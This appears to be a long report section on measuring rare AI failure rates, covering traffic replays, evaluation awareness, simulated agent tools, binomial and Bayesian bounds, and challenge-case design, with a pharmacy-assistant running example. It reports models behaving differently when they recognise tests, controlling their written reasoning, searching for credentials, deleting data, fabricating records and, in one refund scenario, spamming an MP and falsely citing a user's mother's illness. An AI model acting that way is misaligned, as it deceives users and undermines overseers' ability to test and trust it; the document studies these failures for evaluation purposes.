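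The history of the forecasts also calls for some caution. OpenAI's announcement describes the GPT-5.4 predictions as pre-registered, meaning that the researchers filed them publicly in advance. They filed a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new predictions on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. After seeing the results, they found mistakes in both forecasts they were comparing with their own. Correcting these made the simulation look less good, and the number of categories in which it led the Challenging Prompts fell from 8 of 9 to 6. Williams and colleagues report all of this and say that the corrected comparison should not count as confirmation.

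### Errors from the replay and errors from changed use

Such a forecast can be wrong because the replay differed from the real service, or because people started having different conversations. To separate these causes, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 replay its own real conversations after its release. Any difference between that run and GPT-5.4's real behaviour must come from the replay environment, since the model and the conversations are the same. To measure the effect of changed conversations, they compared two replays by GPT-5.4, one using GPT-5.2's old conversations and the other using its own.

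Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect replay, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the live service's, a mismatch they have since corrected. This is encouraging because engineers can fix a replay more easily than they can predict what people will ask next. The pharmacy would make a similar mistake if it replayed last winter's questions with this summer's drug database, or without the customer records that the live assistant can read.

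The finding that changed use caused the smaller error comes from four models in one series, released over about seven months to much the same public. The researchers warn that this error may not stay small after a large change in what a model can do. They also found that rates of misbehaviour varied considerably within the life of a single model. In the typical category, rates varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, although OpenAI had adjusted its models' standing instructions during those periods, which may explain some of the variation. The researchers had drawn their prefixes from a long period and later concluded that the most recent conversations would probably have been better.

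That advice has a drawback where use is seasonal. A sample from August will contain few questions about children's cough medicine, however recent it is. The pharmacy could draw most of its sample from the latest month and add conversations from the previous winter as a separate stratum. It should also expect the launch itself to change what people ask. If the assistant is available at midnight, people will ask it questions then, and customers who find that it answers questions about doses well may start to ask it about symptoms. The pharmacy could check for such changes by repeating the sample a month after launch and comparing each stratum's share with its share before launch.

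Recent traffic is of little help in measuring very rare failures. OpenAI does not expect the method, at the scale of its experiments, to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. After studying about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, the researchers claimed only that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred more than about three times per 100,000 replies. They assumed that their audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times.

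### Models that recognise a test

A sample can resemble real traffic in every way the testers thought of and still mislead them if the model recognises a test and behaves differently. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. Williams and colleagues measured it by giving records of GPT-5.2's work to another copy of the model and asking whether each came from real use or a test. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For six traditional groups of tests, covering mathematics, coding and kinds of misconduct, the figure ranged from 98.9% to 100%.

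The tests were usually recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file with a name like "solution.py". When the model mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not be thinking about it while it works, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that its alignment was being evaluated. Such statements appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones, and 26.8% of tests for *scheming*, meaning covert work by a model against the people in charge of it.

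A model can behave worse when it suspects a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how they will be graded or monitored. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A model that thinks an obstacle is part of a puzzle may try to get around it, whereas in real work it would stop. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test could help to choose between models even though its failure rates were too high.

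Developers have begun to discount some of their own results for this reason. The programmer Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's safety report on Claude Haiku 4.5, in which the company withheld the full results of three extreme scenarios, including blackmail and attempted murder. The model had often remarked that the scenarios were tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behaviour to represent what it would do in a real emergency. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more than earlier models did, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. The trend continued in late 2026, when OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

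For an ordinary chatbot, replaying real conversations removes most of the clues that it is being tested, because people with actual problems wrote the replayed user messages. The pharmacy's testers could lose this advantage by correcting the customers' spelling or adding a line telling the assistant to treat the conversation as a safety exercise.

### Agents that use tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the system acts as well as talks. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task, reading files, changing them and sending requests over a network. By the time of the test, the files have changed. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

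Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model play the part of the tools and write the response that each call would have received. To keep these responses realistic, they gave it four aids:

- a record of what happened in the original task;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which it could run commands;
- a searchable collection of past tool calls and their responses;
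- access to network services that let it read but not change anything.

The researchers tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, originally done with GPT-5.4 and replayed with GPT-5.5. They then gave another model pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. This judge picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected by chance. But the researchers had adjusted the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds, so a judge that had no part in those rounds might have picked the real run more often.

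OpenAI used the method again in September 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge. Sol judged the simulated runs to be real 42.6% of the time. Both models replayed the same 54,218 tasks. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) for serious misbehaviour, meaning conduct that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. However, it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. OpenAI regards the results as evidence about use by its own staff, which differs from use by the public.

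These replays resembled real work less closely than the earlier chatbot ones. Astra's reasoning showed signs of evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks and Sol's in 2.8%, against 0.76% in the original traffic. A mixture of other models had produced that traffic, so part of the gap may reflect differences between models rather than flaws in the simulation. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed these signs, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags. This is only partly reassuring, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down, and OpenAI also found that Astra can control what appears in its written reasoning better than Sol can.

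Astra's improvement was smaller in these simulations than in some of the tests designed to provoke misconduct. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, makes this point about the planted-target exercise described earlier, in which Sol often attacked and Astra never did. OpenAI had designed that exercise after a real security incident. The critique estimates that the improvement is a factor of two or three in more realistic settings, which fits the drop from 73 flags to 34. The smaller improvement is probably the better guide for someone deciding whether to give Astra to a team of programmers.

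The pharmacy has an easier job because its assistant only reads the drug database and the customer's record. The testers can give the assistant copies of both as they stood on the day of the original conversation. If the chain later lets the assistant order refills, the testers will also need a simulated ordering system.

### Replays without the developer's logs

Outside researchers can't see the conversations OpenAI holds. To find out how much this matters, Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave people free use of ChatGPT in return for permission to publish their conversations. Williams and colleagues randomly sampled 100,000 of these conversations and had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in each one.

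The forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent traffic. Forecasts from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use such data to learn roughly which failures are common, but not to show reliably that a rate is just below a limit.

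Dishonest conduct is also harder for outsiders to assess, because OpenAI's graders judge whether the model meant to deceive by reading its private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. Without that reasoning, the average error in those categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance. WildChat also consists of old ChatGPT conversations, so it may be a better guide to OpenAI's models than to other companies' models.

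A business that buys a model is in a better position than these researchers if it has its own log of conversations. The pharmacy can remove the names from its customers' questions and replay them through the supplier's model, with the instructions and database that the finished assistant will use. Its 100,000 conversations a month are more useful here than OpenAI's 1.3 million, because nearly all of the pharmacy's are about medicines. After the launch, the testers can grade a random sample of live conversations by the same written rule to see how accurate their forecast was.

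## What a failure count or a clean result says about the failure rate

Suppose the pharmacy's testers draw 3,000 conversations at random, and the pharmacists who grade them find no serious errors. The managers have agreed to tolerate 50 serious errors in 100,000 conversations a month, a rate of 0.05%. Finding no errors in 3,000 conversations isn't enough to show that the assistant meets that limit.

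### The upper bound after a clean test

If the assistant's true rate of serious errors is *p*, a randomly drawn conversation has a probability of 1 − *p* of containing none. If the conversations are independent, the probability that all *n* are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a rate of 0.1% and 3,000 conversations, that is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. An assistant that makes 100 serious errors a month, twice the tolerance, would therefore pass this test about one time in twenty.

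The *upper bound* is the highest failure rate still compatible with the results, here at 95% confidence. For a clean test, it is the rate at which a clean result would have a probability of just 5%. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small rates the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so the bound is close to 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the *rule of three*. For 3,000 clean conversations, both formulas give a bound of 0.1%, or 100 serious errors a month.

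The upper bound is much higher for high-risk conversations, because a simple random sample of 3,000 contains only about 30 of them. If all 30 are clean, the upper bound on their failure rate is 9.5%. At that rate, the assistant would get 95 of the month's 1,000 high-risk conversations seriously wrong. A clean result on the stratified sample described earlier, which includes 500 high-risk conversations, would have lowered the bound to 0.6%.

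Solving for *n* instead gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), the number of clean cases a tester needs to support a given limit *p*. The last column shows how many cases the tester needs if one of them is a failure.

| Limit on the failure rate | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | about 470 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |
| 0.05% (the pharmacy's limit) | 5,990 | about 9,490 |
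| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | about 474,000 |

The pharmacy needs about 6,000 clean conversations, twice as many as it has.

A short test can easily record no failures even when the system sometimes fails. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes a study of a language model working with a tool that failed at random, at rates the researchers had set. At the three lowest rates, 0.1%, 0.05% and 0.01%, they ran 90 sets of 50 trials, and the tool never failed. This was close to the result expected by chance, which was about 88 sets without a failure.

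### When the test finds failures

If the pharmacists find one serious error in the 3,000 conversations, the observed rate is 0.033%, which is below the tolerance. The upper bound is now the rate at which the probability of finding *one or fewer* errors would be 5%. For *k* failures in *n* cases, it is the value of *p* that solves

Σ C(*n*, *i*) · *p*^*i* · (1 − *p*)^(*n*−*i*) = 0.05,

where the sum runs from *i* = 0 to *k*, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* cases out of *n*. Statisticians call this the exact binomial, or Clopper–Pearson, bound. One error in 3,000 gives 0.158%, or 158 a month.

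A tester who also wants a lower limit can allow a 2.5% chance of error at each end. Kaur does this for the Claude 2 result described earlier, in which 4 of 328 harmful prompts produced a bad response. The 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%, so the true rate per prompt could be more than twice the observed 1.2%.

The margin of error in most introductory textbooks doesn't work when a test finds no failures. It is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), with the observed rate in place of *p*, so zero failures give a margin of zero and the test appears to prove that the system never fails. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1997 emergency medicine paper that warned doctors about this and recommended exact intervals or the rule of three.

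Good systems often fail a test that allows no errors. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that an event with a true rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of not occurring in the 299 trials needed to support a limit of 1%. Similarly, a pharmacy assistant that made 25 serious errors a month, half the tolerance, would complete 5,990 conversations without one only about 22% of the time. If the managers decided in advance to allow up to three errors, this assistant would pass 46% of the time, but the test would need about 15,500 conversations.

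### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

An upper bound shows which rates a test has made implausible, but not how far the result should move a manager who was already unsure. Kaur measures that with the likelihood ratio, introduced earlier as the probability of a result from an unsafe system divided by its probability from an acceptable one. If the unsafe system fails at a rate *p*ᵤ and the acceptable one at a rate *p*ₐ, the ratio for a clean test is

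Λ₀ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₐ)]^*n*.

If one assistant makes 100 serious errors a month and another makes 50, a run of 3,000 clean conversations is about 4.5 times as likely to come from the better assistant. A run of 6,000 is 20 times as likely. A regulator who needed a factor of 100, as in Kaur's example of the loss ratio, would have to see 9,204 clean conversations.

For small rates, the logarithm of the ratio is roughly −*n*(*p*ᵤ − *p*ₐ), the difference between the two systems' expected numbers of failures, so a clean result means less as failures get rarer. In 520 tests, a system with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times, so seeing no failures would be surprising. A system that fails once in 100,000 tests would almost certainly pass all 520, whether or not that rate was acceptable.

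One observed failure behaves differently. Kaur compares it with a clean result for a test of 520 prompts, assuming that the acceptable rate is always half the unsafe one. Converted from bits into plain ratios, the results are:

| Unsafe rate / acceptable rate | No failures in 520 | One failure in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% / 0.5% | 13.7 times as likely if acceptable | 6.8 times as likely if acceptable |
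| 0.5% / 0.25% | 3.7 times as likely if acceptable | 1.8 times as likely if acceptable |
| 0.1% / 0.05% | 1.3 times as likely if acceptable | 1.5 times as likely if unsafe |
| 0.01% / 0.005% | 1.03 times as likely if acceptable | 1.95 times as likely if unsafe |
| 0.001% / 0.0005% | 1.003 times as likely if acceptable | 1.99 times as likely if unsafe |

One failure and a clean result are equally strong evidence when the unsafe rate is about 0.69/*n*, which is 0.13% for 520 prompts. Below that rate the failure is stronger evidence, and above it the clean result is. Kaur uses the second case to argue against critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether.

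That argument needs some care, because a single failure can favour either system, depending on the rate. At twice the crossing rate, one failure in 520 is no evidence either way. At higher rates it favours the acceptable system, since the unsafe one should have failed more often. In the top row of the table, both results therefore favour the acceptable system, and the clean result does so more strongly. The comparison also covers only failure rates. A pharmacist who found one wrong overdose answer in 3,000 conversations would want the fault repaired even if the count favoured the better assistant.

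### Kaur's audit of eight test suites

Kaur applied this arithmetic to eight widely used sets of test prompts for language models. The smallest, XSTest, has 250 prompts, and the largest, a subset of SafetyBench, has 2,100. Seven of the eight have the 299 prompts needed to support a 1% limit on the failure rate, but none has the 2,995 needed for 0.1%. A model that produced harmful output on 0.1% of prompts would have a 59% chance of a clean result on AdvBench, which has 520 prompts, and a 73% chance on StrongREJECT, which has 313.

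Comparing two models takes more data than setting a limit on one model's failure rate. If one model fails 1% of the time and another 0.5%, the suites would detect the difference 15% to 59% of the time, depending on their size. Kaur estimates that detecting it 80% of the time would take about 3,700 prompts for each model.

Kaur's audit took only the size of each suite and assumed the failure rates. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 prompts are harmless questions that a model might wrongly refuse, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice exam. So the audit doesn't rank the suites by quality. However large a set of attack prompts is, a clean result on it puts no limit on the failure rate in ordinary use. The arithmetic on size is still hard to dispute, but developers rarely publish enough for a reader to do it. In nine safety reports from AI companies, Kaur found only one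 rate of harm reported with the exact numbers of failures and trials.

### What weakens the arithmetic

All these formulas assume independent cases, correct grading and a plan fixed in advance. If any of these assumptions is false, the true upper bound is usually higher than the calculated one.

Related cases are the most common problem. Suppose the pharmacy's testers save effort by choosing 300 customers and grading ten conversations from each. One customer's conversations, like the replies within a conversation, tend to fail together. Survey statisticians correct for this with the *design effect*,

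design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

where *m* is the number of cases in each group and ρ, the correlation within groups, runs from 0 for unrelated cases to 1 for cases that always fail or pass together. With *m* = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 3,000 conversations are then worth about 1,580 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.19%, or 190 serious errors a month.

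Kaur warns that putting this reduced number into the binomial formula gives only an approximation, and recommends a model that includes the correlation directly. A clean test has no failures from which to estimate ρ. The pharmacy could instead estimate it from minor errors, which are more common, and assume that serious errors cluster to about the same degree.

Asking the same question repeatedly is an extreme case of this. Anthropic's testers did so with Claude 2, and Anthropic noted that the model went wrong in about half of its responses to one flagged prompt. With five responses per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,640 responses would provide about as much information as 550 independent ones. Repeating a particular overdose question helps testers find out how reliably the assistant answers it, but 3,000 answers to ten questions are evidence about only those ten questions.

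Graders also miss errors, and a clean result limits only the rate of errors they would have caught. If the pharmacy's graders catch 80% of serious errors, the upper bound on all serious errors is 0.1% divided by 0.8, or 0.125%, and the number of clean conversations needed to meet the tolerance rises from about 6,000 to about 7,500. The pharmacy can check its graders by planting known errors among the conversations, but it needs to plant many. Even if the graders caught all 20 planted errors, they might still be missing up to 14% of such errors, by the same formula as before. Real errors may also be harder to spot than planted ones.

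The failure rate also depends on what counts as an error. Kaur points out that a grader who also flags borderline answers will find a higher failure rate in the same system, which makes the rate easier to measure. The pharmacy could get a useful estimate from a smaller sample by counting every unsafe answer instead of only the serious ones, but the managers would still have to judge how many of the unsafe answers were serious.

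The last assumption is easy to break without meaning to. Suppose the testers plan to grade 5,990 conversations and find one serious error. The table above suggests that about 9,490 conversations with one error would also meet the limit, so they grade another 3,500, find nothing more and declare success. Each calculation is correct alone, but the assistant has now had two chances to pass. One with a true rate of exactly 0.05% would pass the first test 5% of the time and get through on the extension another 2.6% of the time, so the real confidence is about 92%. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, make the general point that a rule chosen after seeing results, or one that can also accept a system after a failure, needs a calculation of its own. (They study dangerous tasks that an AI agent may attempt many times, where a clean record of single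 attempts doesn't directly limit the risk from a long campaign.)

Throwing away every sample that contains an error and drawing a new one is worse, because an assistant right at the limit would then have a 40% chance of producing a clean sample within ten tries.

### Rates that sampling cannot reach

Some systems need a failure rate so low that nobody could run enough tests to confirm it. Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, worked this out for aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A typical requirement was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met it would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average to see one failure.

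Butler and Finelli also examined two ways of avoiding this wait. One is to track how a program's failure rate falls as engineers fix its faults, and extrapolate. They tried this with data from six small programs. One program failed on 98% of inputs with its first fault and on 0.08% with its sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to meet the requirement, and finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years.

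The other way is redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system takes a majority vote. If each version failed independently on one input in a million, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program each ran on a million inputs, and they failed together far more often than independence would predict. Testers would again need an impossibly long test to show that joint failures are rare enough. A second language model that checks the pharmacy assistant's answers raises the same doubt, since both models may have learned the same wrong dose from the same websites.

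Butler and Finelli make one exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the wait would fall to 1.3 years. Chatbots benefit from this because a company can run thousands of conversations at once. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports a direct count of 8 failures in 100,000 replies, which gives a 95% interval for the failure rate of about 3.5 to 15.8 per 100,000. The paper also tries to estimate such rates from far fewer replies by amplifying the failure in altered versions of the model and extrapolating back. These estimates become less certain the further they extrapolate, and the published error bands assume a straight-line trend.

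Grading is the slow part for the pharmacy. If a pharmacist takes three minutes to read a conversation, reading 6,000 conversations takes 300 hours, which a chain could manage. Reading the 299,572 needed to support a limit of 0.001% would take one pharmacist more than seven years of full-time work. Kaur gives a similar boundary for language models. If a developer can run at most 100,000 tests, even a clean result would not double the odds that the system is acceptable when the failures in question are rarer than about 1.4 in 100,000.

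### Driving miles

Whether a rate is within reach of testing often depends on which kind of failure the testers count. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers in the United States. They did this for deaths, injuries and crashes, at 95% confidence:

| Aim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
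|---|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no higher than the human one, with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate a rate like the human one to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Have an 80% chance of proving a real 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The first figure comes from the clean-result formula. The second comes from the number of deaths needed for a precise estimate, (1.96/0.2)², or about 96. A car as safe as a human driver would have to travel 8.8 billion miles to be involved in that many deaths. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the first distance and 400 years to cover the second. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone.

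A decade later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has nearly reached the smallest of the mileage figures for deaths. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. But *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026) reports that a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Even if that were the only death, the upper bound, which counts deaths regardless of fault, would be about 1.7 per 100 million miles, above the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) notes that the company still has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

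The same miles are more than enough to compare injury crashes. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. Waymo chose this comparison itself, but an insurers' research institute also found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile in a separate study of 50 million of Waymo's miles. A difference this large takes far fewer miles to detect than the 20% improvement in the table. But Waymo drove these miles while carrying passengers, so most of this evidence did not exist when it had to decide whether to start carrying them.

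### What prior evidence can add

Managers usually know more about a system than its test results. The pharmacy may have inspected the drug database, or used an earlier version of the assistant for a year. Bayesian methods combine such knowledge with the test results to give the probability that the system is better than the bound, which is a more natural question than the one ordinary confidence answers. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that ordinary 95% confidence means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing, not that this system has a 95% probability of being better than the bound. To calculate that probability, an assessor needs a *prior*, a statement of how likely each possible failure rate was before the test.

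Assessors often choose a prior for mathematical convenience, which can introduce assumptions that nobody holds. Data with many failures would soon outweigh those assumptions, but when there are few or no failures, the choice of prior can determine the estimated failure rate.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues therefore use *conservative Bayesian inference*, which asks the assessor only for a partial belief, such as being 80% confident that the failure rate is below some ambitious target. Many different priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer. If θ is the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than a target ε, then after *n* clean tests the confidence that it is no higher than a looser limit *p* is at least

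θ(1 − ε)^*n* / [θ(1 − ε)^*n* + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)^*n*].

The least favourable prior puts all the good systems exactly at the target and all the bad ones just above the limit, where they are hardest to tell apart.

Suppose the pharmacy's engineers aimed for 10 serious errors a month, or 0.01%, and the managers want to be 95% sure that the rate is within the tolerance of 0.05%. The ordinary calculation requires 5,990 clean conversations. If the managers start out 50% confident that the engineers succeeded, they need more, about 7,400. At 80% they need about 3,900, at 90% about 1,900, and at 95% none. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise finds that relatively high confidence beforehand could make road testing of self-driving cars feasible.

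So the method can save a lot of testing, but it relies on confidence that needs its own justification. Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar systems, checked in similar ways, turned out to be sound. They are most hopeful about simple safety components that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that stops a car. The pharmacy's equivalent might be a short program that blocks any dose above the database's maximum. Such a program would justify some confidence about overdoses, but very little about whether the assistant recognises a frightened parent's vague message as an emergency.

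A failure can also undo most of the benefit. If the managers who started with 80% confidence found one serious error in their 3,900 conversations, the guaranteed confidence would drop from 95% to about 35%, assuming no assistant could make fewer than one such error a month. The drop is large because an error would be very unlikely if the system were as good as they had hoped, so finding one is strong evidence that it isn't.

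Later work has relaxed some of the method's assumptions. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, extended it to tests whose failures may come in clusters. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version for staged release, in which a developer limits the early use of a self-driving car and expands it as the car builds a record of safe operation. Each stage requires confidence only about a limited period ahead, which takes much less evidence than a claim about the car's whole working life. The pharmacy could do the same by first opening the assistant to 2% of its customers. Even if the assistant's serious-error rate were at the upper bound of 0.1%, it would make about two serious errors in the first month.

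## Building a set of rare and dangerous cases

The hard part of building a set of challenge cases is knowing which questions to write. Without guidance, pharmacists will write mostly about mistakes they have seen people make, and a language model may make different ones.

### Where the cases come from

Testers can find rare and dangerous cases by starting from the harm and working backwards. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a paper on testing models for dangerous abilities, recommends describing the threat before designing the test. The pharmacy's equivalent is a *hazard analysis*, a list of the ways a customer could come to serious harm and the steps that lead there. For example, a child could get far too much paracetamol because the assistant reads 2.5 ml as 25 ml, assumes the weaker of two syrups when the parent has the stronger one, takes a weight in pounds for kilograms, or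 gives an otherwise correct dose without asking what the child has already taken. Testers can then write many questions for each type of error.

The chain's records of dispensing errors and complaints will add types of cases that nobody thought of. AI companies use their own accidents in the same way. Anthropic built a simulation of a cybersecurity incident involving its model Claude Mythos 5, then tested two newer models in it. Both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had, though still at rates that concerned the company. They took these actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result means for real work.

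People who see different parts of the problem will suggest different cases. A nurse on a poisons helpline knows what frightened parents leave out, and the staff who answer the chain's phones know what customers call their tablets. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a guide for outside researchers, calls for expert input, especially on borderline cases between a pass and a fail.

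Software can also search for cases. OpenAI uses auditor agents, AI systems that change a task or its setting, observe how another model responds, and adapt their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a job and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. When an audit exposes a gap in OpenAI's fixed tests, the company checks the finding and builds a new fixed test from it. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a public tool of this kind. Anthropic added 70 scenarios to the tool and made its tests harder for a model to recognise as tests.

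Before a case goes into the set, someone has to check that it could occur in the named use. The FDA places the same limit on its stress tests, and Anthropic's guide lists choosing scenarios for shock value as a common fault. For example, a pharmacist might write a question from a customer who takes eleven medicines and gives the exact dose of each. Customers who take that many medicines exist, but they are more likely to type "my heart pills and the water tablet", so the testers should rewrite the question instead of dropping it. They should also keep a question that no one on the staff has heard if a customer could ask it, because the set is meant to cover rare questions.

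The form of the question matters too. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, points out that naming the capital of Laos is a different task from picking it out of four cities. Likewise, a multiple-choice question about iron poisoning tests whether the assistant can recognise the right advice, but customers won't supply options, so the assistant will have to produce the advice itself.

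### Drawing, writing and searching

Testers can draw rare cases at random from a stratum, write or select them by hand, or search for cases that make the system under test fail. All three methods may uncover the same serious error, but their error counts must be interpreted differently.

Suppose the pharmacy's testers draw 500 high-risk questions at random from the chat log, and the assistant makes a serious error on 10 of them. The error rate is 2%, with an upper bound of about 3.4% by the exact binomial method. This is a fair estimate for all the high-risk questions in the log, but it doesn't account for questions missing from the log, such as the midnight ones.

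The pharmacists also write 200 cases by hand, and the assistant makes a serious error on 14 of them. This 7% rate doesn't measure how often the assistant makes serious errors on what customers send, because the pharmacists wrote the cases. But engineers can investigate each of the 14 errors, and the pharmacy can use the same 200 cases to compare one version of the assistant with the next.

A hand-built case can also show behaviour that a short, ordinary test would never reach. In Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can’t Get?* (2026), six assistants tried to recover £350 for a train ticket after the claims deadline had passed. They could read the live web, but simulated recipients answered all their messages. Over 15 simulated days, Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages, 50 of them to the local MP's office. Fable 5.1 told five organisations about the illness of the user's mother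 and falsely gave it as the reason for the late claim. A single scenario can't show how often an assistant would behave this way, but the possibility should matter to anyone about to give one access to their email.

A search is different again, because each attempt depends on the results of the last. Suppose a program tries 5,000 wordings of the question about iron tablets and finds 40 that produce serious errors. The error rate of 40 in 5,000 depends largely on the program, which will have spent most of its attempts on wordings similar to those that had already produced errors. If it finds no errors, the pharmacy knows only that this program found none in 5,000 attempts. The 40 wordings are also a poor basis for comparing this assistant with a rival, since the program picked them because they caused errors in this one.

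They can even make it look as if a fault has been fixed when it hasn't. A language model may get a question wrong on only one attempt in ten. If that were true of all 40 wordings, the assistant would fail only about four of them the next time, even if nobody had changed anything. The testers should therefore ask each question many times before the engineers start work, and the same number of times afterwards.

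### Sizes, pass marks and correct answers

A set of 200 cases may include only three of a particular type, which the total doesn't show. In *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) suggest dividing the situations an AI agent may meet into regions, by features such as its task, its tools and the severity of a mistake. They suggest then choosing scenarios according to how often each region comes up and how much harm is possible there. In its guide, Anthropic suggests at least 100 distinct items for a test made up of complicated conversations, and at least 1,000 for one made up of single questions. These are rough figures for a whole test, so a test that meets them may still have few cases of each type.

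The pharmacy's 200 cases might divide like this:

| Type of case | Main source | Cases | Serious errors allowed | Serious errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible overdose in a child | Hazard analysis | 60 | 0 | 3 |
| Dose questions about brands with similar names | Past dispensing errors | 50 | 0 | 1 |
| Dangerous combinations, with one medicine described but not named | Pharmacists | 50 | 2 | 7 |
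| Emergencies mentioned vaguely or late in the conversation | Telephone staff | 40 | 1 | 3 |

The managers could choose the pass marks by having the chain's own staff answer the same questions and requiring the assistant to do no worse. They need to set the marks before they see the assistant's results, for the same reason they fixed the tolerance in advance. With so few cases, the difference between one error and three could easily be luck, so the marks are more useful for deciding which types of case need work than for ranking the assistant against the staff.

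The pharmacists also have to add the correct answer for each case to the written grading rule. In the case of the toddler and the iron tablets, the assistant may ask about their strength only after bringing in the duty pharmacist. Two pharmacists should write these requirements separately, because they will sometimes disagree.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) faced this difficulty in *TASTE* when assessing the quality of AI safety research proposals, for which there is no answer key. They had experienced researchers score the proposals, discuss their disagreements and then revise their scores. They kept only the judgements in which the researchers were highly confident, which left 92 pairs of proposals. Even then, they estimated that a human researcher would agree with the recorded preference 77% of the time.

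Discarding disputed cases makes the answer key more reliable, but it may also remove the hardest questions. The pharmacy could keep a disputed case and fail only the answers that both pharmacists consider unsafe.

Some cases should have an ordinary answer. Anthropic's guide recommends testing for needless refusals as well as harmful replies, and emergencies alone can't test for needless refusals. For each emergency, the pharmacists could write a similar but harmless case, such as a parent who has given the correct dose and wants to know when the next is due. An assistant that sent every worried parent to hospital would fail these cases even though it handled the emergencies correctly.

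### The chest X-ray study at Trillium Health Partners

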